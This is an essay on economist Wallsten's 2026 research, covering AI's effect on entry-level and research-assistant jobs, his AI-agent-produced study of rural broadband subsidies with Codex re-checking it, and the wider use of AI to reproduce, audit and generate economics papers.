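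Both American results can be true. A graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a restaurant is missing from the count of young programmers, but she isn't unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only about 2 percent. But under Wallsten's argument, the restaurant job is a loss if it teaches her nothing about software. Unemployment rates, payroll counts and the French hiring data would not record that loss.

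In November 2026, Wallsten examined his own profession in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, counting how many of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research thanked a research assistant. The share fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT's release to 37 percent after it, and part of that drop may be a return to normal after unusually high years in 2021 and 2022. Outside a small series on methods, the share did not fall more where more authors said they had used AI. The overall drop is much smaller than "I no longer need RAs" would suggest, though papers appear long after the hiring decisions behind them.

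Evidence on the training itself is thinner. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, detected AI-generated writing in 29 percent of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, up from none before 2023. Graduates who used it were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same program and year. They think AI is displacing part of the work that builds expertise. But students who already planned to leave academia may have cared less about writing the dissertation themselves, and the amount of AI-written text in a dissertation does not measure what the student failed to learn.

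### His place in the Washington debate

Some Washington think tanks reject the alarm about beginners. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, treats it as panic. Its author had bet ten years earlier that by June 2025 unemployment would be below 7.5 percent and more than 60 percent of adults would be in the labor force, and he won. His win is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, but Wallsten made no such prediction, and beginners could lose their training while both numbers stayed healthy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* raises a stronger objection, one Wallsten would normally make himself, that the evidence is inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

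Others share his concern about learning. A task force at the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, described entry-level jobs as traditional on-ramps to professional development in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026). In testimony, Heck warned the Senate committee that handles labor and education that AI can remove what a worker learns from a job, even if the job survives. Wallsten hardly considers this possibility in his essay, though an assistant who keeps the job but passes every dataset to Claude may learn no more than someone who was never hired.

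The remedies discussed in 2026 mostly deal with income. Brookings lists taxes on companies' AI use and public funds that would share AI's profits. A fund could compensate people who lose work, but it would not train them. A tax would make junior staff cheaper relative to AI, but in the example above, doubling the price of AI would close only $1,000 of a $59,000 gap.

Wallsten was once a staff economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Jason Furman ran under Barack Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman stood by his comment that if he ran the council today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were going to get them. He excused the choice by pointing out that the loss of training hurts society rather than the employer, but the council cannot use that excuse because it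 is part of the government.

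## His AI-assisted study and what it implies for policy evidence, October and November 2026

Rural areas of the United States often get fast internet service late, because few customers share the cost of each mile of cable. Governments spend billions of dollars to bring it sooner. In *Already Being Built*, Wallsten (2026) studied four federal and two state programs to find out how much of the new service in subsidized areas was due to the subsidies. He concluded that, through 2025, the programs had mostly paid for service that was coming anyway. AI agents did most of the work on the hundred-page report, so the reliability of its conclusion depends partly on how well they did it.

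### One program, step by step

In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held an auction for the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF), worth $9.2 billion. Some winning companies later withdrew, and the FCC rejected others. The areas they had won make a plausible comparison group because companies had wanted to build there too. Wallsten ranked this comparison the most credible of those for the four federal programs.

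Wallsten measured the share of locations (homes and business buildings) where a wired or licensed wireless connection with at least 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads was available. Between June 2022 and December 2025, that share rose by 49 percentage points in the subsidized areas and by 30 points in the comparison areas. The difference is 19 points, but his estimate is 17 because he compared areas within matched groups and gave more weight to groups with more subsidized locations.

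Of every 100 subsidized locations, 21 had service at the start and 30 still had none at the end. The other 49 gained it, 17 because of the subsidy and 32 that would have gained it by then anyway. The data end in December 2025, so they can't show how much longer those 17 would have gone without service if there had been no subsidy.

Wallsten also converted the effect into time and got an average of 0.32 extra years of service per location, based on the actual path of the subsidized areas' lead. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. If the lead had grown steadily from zero to 17 locations per 100 over three and a half years, it would have averaged 8.5 locations. That makes about 30 extra years of service per 100 locations, or 0.30 years each. By the end of 2025 the public had paid $610 per subsidized location, which, divided by 0.32, is about $1,900 for each year of earlier service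 at one location. That is roughly $160 a month, so the program breaks even only if the service is worth that much to the household and everyone else, beyond what the household pays for it.

The cost of each year of earlier service could still change a lot. RDOF pays out over ten years and will cost $1,740 per location in total. For the cost per year of earlier service to stay at $1,900, the subsidy would eventually have to bring service forward by an average of 0.92 years. That would require the subsidized areas to keep their 17-point lead over the comparison areas for another three and a half years. If the comparison areas catch up sooner, each year of earlier service will have cost more.

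Wallsten found large differences among the six programs. The gains and effects below are in percentage points, and the last column gives the public cost of bringing service to one location one year earlier.

| Program | Comparison areas | Gain with subsidy | Gain without | Estimated effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDOF | Winners that withdrew or that the FCC rejected | 49 | 30 | 17 | $1,900 |
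| CAF II, a 2018 federal auction | Areas with bids but no award | 35 | 24 | 10 | At least $2,080 |
| Enhanced A-CAM, a 2023 federal offer to carriers | Carriers that declined | 8 | 7 | None detectable | – |
| Capital Projects Fund, federal, from 2022 | Equally unserved blocks in the same counties | 55 | 51 | 3.5 | $7,100 to $11,600 |
| Wisconsin grants | Applications ranked below the cutoff | 81 | 39 | 43 | $2,850 |
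| New York grants | Blocks the state awarded to satellite | – | – | 4 | $18,000 |

Wisconsin is an exception to the headline finding. Its grants caused more than half of the gain in the areas they reached, although some of the gap between winning and losing areas may reflect weaker projects, since the state had ranked the losing applications lower. New York's result depends heavily on which outcome is measured. The state set out to build fiber, and Wallsten found that it got fiber service five years earlier at about $1,100 a year per location, a sixteenth of the price in the table.

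Six weeks after Wallsten's report, the Phoenix Center, another think tank, published its own study of RDOF. *Phoenix Center Study Says Rural Digital Fund Subsidies Weren't Necessary* (Keith, 2026) reports that roughly 70 percent of the subsidies the study examined went to deployment that would have happened without federal support. The nearest figure in Wallsten's results is 32 of 49 newly served locations, or 65 percent. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since the first is a share of money and the second a share of locations, but both studies indicate that RDOF mainly sped up construction.

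### Who did what

Wallsten chose the questions, the study designs and the comparison groups. Anthropic's Claude, running as an agent, assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, produced the tables and figures, and drafted text. Wallsten reviewed the results and design choices at each step and read some but not all of the code. He finished in about two weeks without a research assistant, and estimated that such a project would once have taken him a year with one. In an October 17 essay, *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?*, Wallsten (2026) put the cost of his AI assistants at a few hundred dollars.

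OpenAI's agent Codex then checked the work. It wrote its own code and used the project's existing data to re-estimate every family of regressions, the statistical models behind the results. It also compared substantial parts of the data assembly with the written methods. Of the 563 numbers in the report's tables, counting repeats, 561 matched at the printed precision. The other two were rounding errors in converting coefficients to percentages.

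This kind of check is good at catching slips in code, such as a formula with the wrong sign or a number in the wrong cell of a table, because two separately written programs seldom contain the same slip. AI models may share habits, though, such as how they treat missing values. In 2024 Wallsten had to think of the stray spaces himself. Codex could have caught a similar mistake in the parts of the data assembly it checked, but not by re-estimating results from a file that was already missing the counties.

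Re-estimation can't reveal a bad comparison group, because both estimates use the same one. Suppose RDOF winners tended to withdraw where building turned out to be expensive, so that the comparison areas would have gained 5 points less than the subsidized ones even without a subsidy. The true effect would then be about 12 points instead of 17, and the two estimates would still match. The estimate could also be too low if some comparison areas got grants from another program, because part of the service that seemed to be "coming anyway" would also have been publicly funded.

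Faults in the original records have the same effect. If companies told the FCC that they offered service where they did not, Claude and Codex would both count those locations as served. The Phoenix Center's study is a better check on such problems than rerunning the regressions, because people outside the project designed it. It would still share any fault in records that both teams used.

### Checking published economics with AI

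Matching 561 out of 563 may still be better than most economists manage. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations in 4,452 articles from the five highest-ranked general economics journals, using the articles' published data and code. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78 percent), counting their appendices. Schwartz did this work as a contractor for Anthropic.

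Discrepancies vary in importance, and an article counts if it has even one. Wallsten's tables, which had two rounding errors, would have counted too. The result does show that AI can do routine checking on a scale nobody had attempted. Earlier studies of this kind covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether results depend on very little data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 percent. That count may overstate the problem, because an article can report many estimates and a small change can double one that is close to zero. Applied to the broadband report, the test would show whether one company or one county accounted for much of RDOF's effect, which matching the report's numbers would not show.

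Reproducing a paper from raw data is a harder test. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quoted an article in The Economist about Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and his colleagues, who had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and with better models the humans' share of the errors rose. Codex's task was easier because it mostly worked from already assembled data. Asking it to rebuild the whole dataset from the FCC's files would have been a stronger check, and probably a cheap one at these prices.

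AI does less well at producing sound papers without human help. The same article reported on APE, a project in which AI agents write economics papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of them and found at least one severe error in 842. The Economist and the verification firm Refine examined 100 papers that top journals had accepted in 2026 and found a grave error in one in ten. These rates are hard to compare because the checkers differed and the journals had already rejected most submissions. For policy, it would be fairer to compare the AI papers with reports that think tanks publish themselves, which often reach officials without outside review.

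Finding the weak point in an argument also remains hard for AI. In an experiment on economic theory papers that Cowen also quoted, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. Although theory papers differ from broadband studies, the work was divided similarly in Wallsten's project, where he picked the comparison groups and the agents did the arithmetic.

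### A study of research assistants without any

Wallsten set tighter rules for his next AI-run study, which counted the research assistants thanked in working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. He fixed the protocol on October 15, before the models had coded any paper, and logged 40 later amendments, each with its date and what had been seen of the data by then. Claude did the work, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. A separate study in another AI system, which started earlier and coded every paper, found the same pattern. Wallsten described the project in *How I'm Writing a Paper About Human Research Assistants Without Any*. That article was dated October 27 on the page of his *Research Roundup* (2026) and later dated November 5, the day after the paper.

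The log lets readers separate what he planned from what he noticed along the way. His most dramatic number comes from the bureau's series on statistical methods, where only 2 of 28 papers (7 percent) thanked an assistant in 2026, down from 29 to 52 percent in each earlier year. Wallsten disclosed that he found this only after looking through every program. The same 28 papers' authors thanked assistants in 39 percent of their other papers that year, so they were still employing them.

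The study's weakness is that it measures AI use by disclosure. About one paper in twenty disclosed AI use, but Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran a commercial detector on the same series and found at least one AI-written passage in roughly a quarter of papers. Gross and colleagues found a similar gap in doctoral dissertations filed in 2026, where fewer than 5 percent disclosed AI use but 29 percent contained AI writing. Most AI use is probably undisclosed, and a detector of AI prose would also miss an economist who used AI only for code. Wallsten found that acknowledgments of research assistants fell no more where disclosed AI use rose, but this is weak evidence on whether AI replaced them.

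Wallsten argued that the drop so far should be small because users need years to reorganize their work around a new tool, as they did with mainframe computers. That is plausible, but a nearly flat line also fits a simpler explanation, that economists still want assistants. Researchers will need later data to distinguish between the two.

### Using expertise and creating it

In the October essay, Wallsten wrote that his new assistants "will never get Ph.D.s". On the broadband project, AI had made the research cheaper but eliminated the training that came with it. He was updating a worry from his 2025 essay for the Technology Policy Institute, and he now treated using expertise and creating it as two separate expenses. Anyone can pay a monthly fee to use the models, but directing them well takes skill that people build up over a long career. He warned that people who look only at the falling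 price of research may conclude that society can stop investing in researchers.

The few hundred dollars does not cover Wallsten's two weeks of work or the decades in which he learned, for instance, to compare RDOF areas with areas where the winners failed, rather than with the rest of rural America. Claude might have proposed a good comparison to someone without that training, since Wallsten says the agents suggested statistical models, but he did not test this. Giving the same question and agents to a beginner would show how much of the report's quality came from him.

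He also thought AI could improve the apprenticeship, a possibility he said he had nearly missed that summer, when he and a colleague gave a new postdoc an assignment. One case can only suggest a better way to train people, and the postdoc had already finished the long education that Wallsten fears others will miss. Still, his position was more hopeful than in 2025.

### When every side has a study

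Wallsten discussed the problem with Jason Furman, who was by then using AI to write whole papers. On the morning of November 18, Furman typed one sentence into a system he calls Paperwright, asking how Britain's minimum wage increase had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later he had a 90-page paper. He told Wallsten in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman 2026) that he "taught a class and had lunch" in the meantime.

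Wallsten then raised the most important question for Congress and federal agencies, which is how to decide which study to believe if every side in a debate can produce a competent-looking one overnight.

Furman makes each Paperwright paper traceable and warns people not to rely on it. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* explains that the system writes and time-stamps its analysis plan before it sees results. Simulated referees then review the paper blind, and other checks compare every number, quotation and citation with its source. The system does not release papers containing numbers it cannot trace, and it supplies the code behind the results. Furman nevertheless calls the papers experiments. He says that nobody has verified or edited them, that they may contain mistakes, and that they do not represent his views.

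One of the five papers he has posted examines whether data centers raise their neighbors' electricity bills, which is a current political dispute. Claude compared residential prices in 182 counties before and after their first data center and found no detectable change. Its most cautious range ran from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 4.5 percent. A rise at the top of that range would add nearly $7 to a $150 monthly bill, so a lobbyist who quoted only "no detectable change" would overstate the result.

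The paper's comparison group is also a problem. Utilities often serve several counties, and if one spreads the cost of a data center over all its customers, prices rise equally in the county with the data center and the county next door. Comparing the two would then show no effect, even though prices had risen. After two rounds of simulated review, the paper's summary still listed an estimate by utility as an open item. The safeguards led to the weakness being disclosed, but a reader has to know why it matters.

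Furman's prompt for that paper was a long paragraph that named the price data, suggested using permits for backup generators to date each opening, and specified the statistical methods. A politician's aide could not have written it without help, which supports Wallsten's view that directing AI still takes expertise. The minimum wage paper is the better test of how far that still holds, because Furman gave the system only a sentence.

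Time-stamped plans don't prevent selective publication. Suppose a program has no effect, and an advocate has AI run 100 independent studies of it. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, each study has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a false benefit, so there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. The advocate can publish that one, with a genuine time-stamped plan, clean code and results that a second AI reproduces exactly, and delete the other 99. When each study took a year and a salary, few people could afford to do this. Wallsten mentions two finance professors who used AI to generate 380 manuscripts in about 12 hours. A public register would help if it required researchers to list every study before running it, but someone would have to enforce that requirement.

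AI checks of research can also be used to attack opponents in a dispute. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author had two AI agents, one built on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, repeat the analysis in papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their work on inequality. A third agent checked the results. Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the author's post listed a number of problems but included no data or code. Cowen publicized it as the midterm elections approached, and Zucman called it a hit job. The method resembles Wallsten's use of Codex, but outsiders could not tell whether the errors were in the papers or in the audit.

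Readers who can't check a study will probably keep relying on people they trust to check it. Wallsten already does this on a small scale in TPI's monthly list of outside research, which includes a paper only if TPI finds it interesting and "the method holds up". Checking still takes an experienced economist's time, even though papers have become easier to produce.
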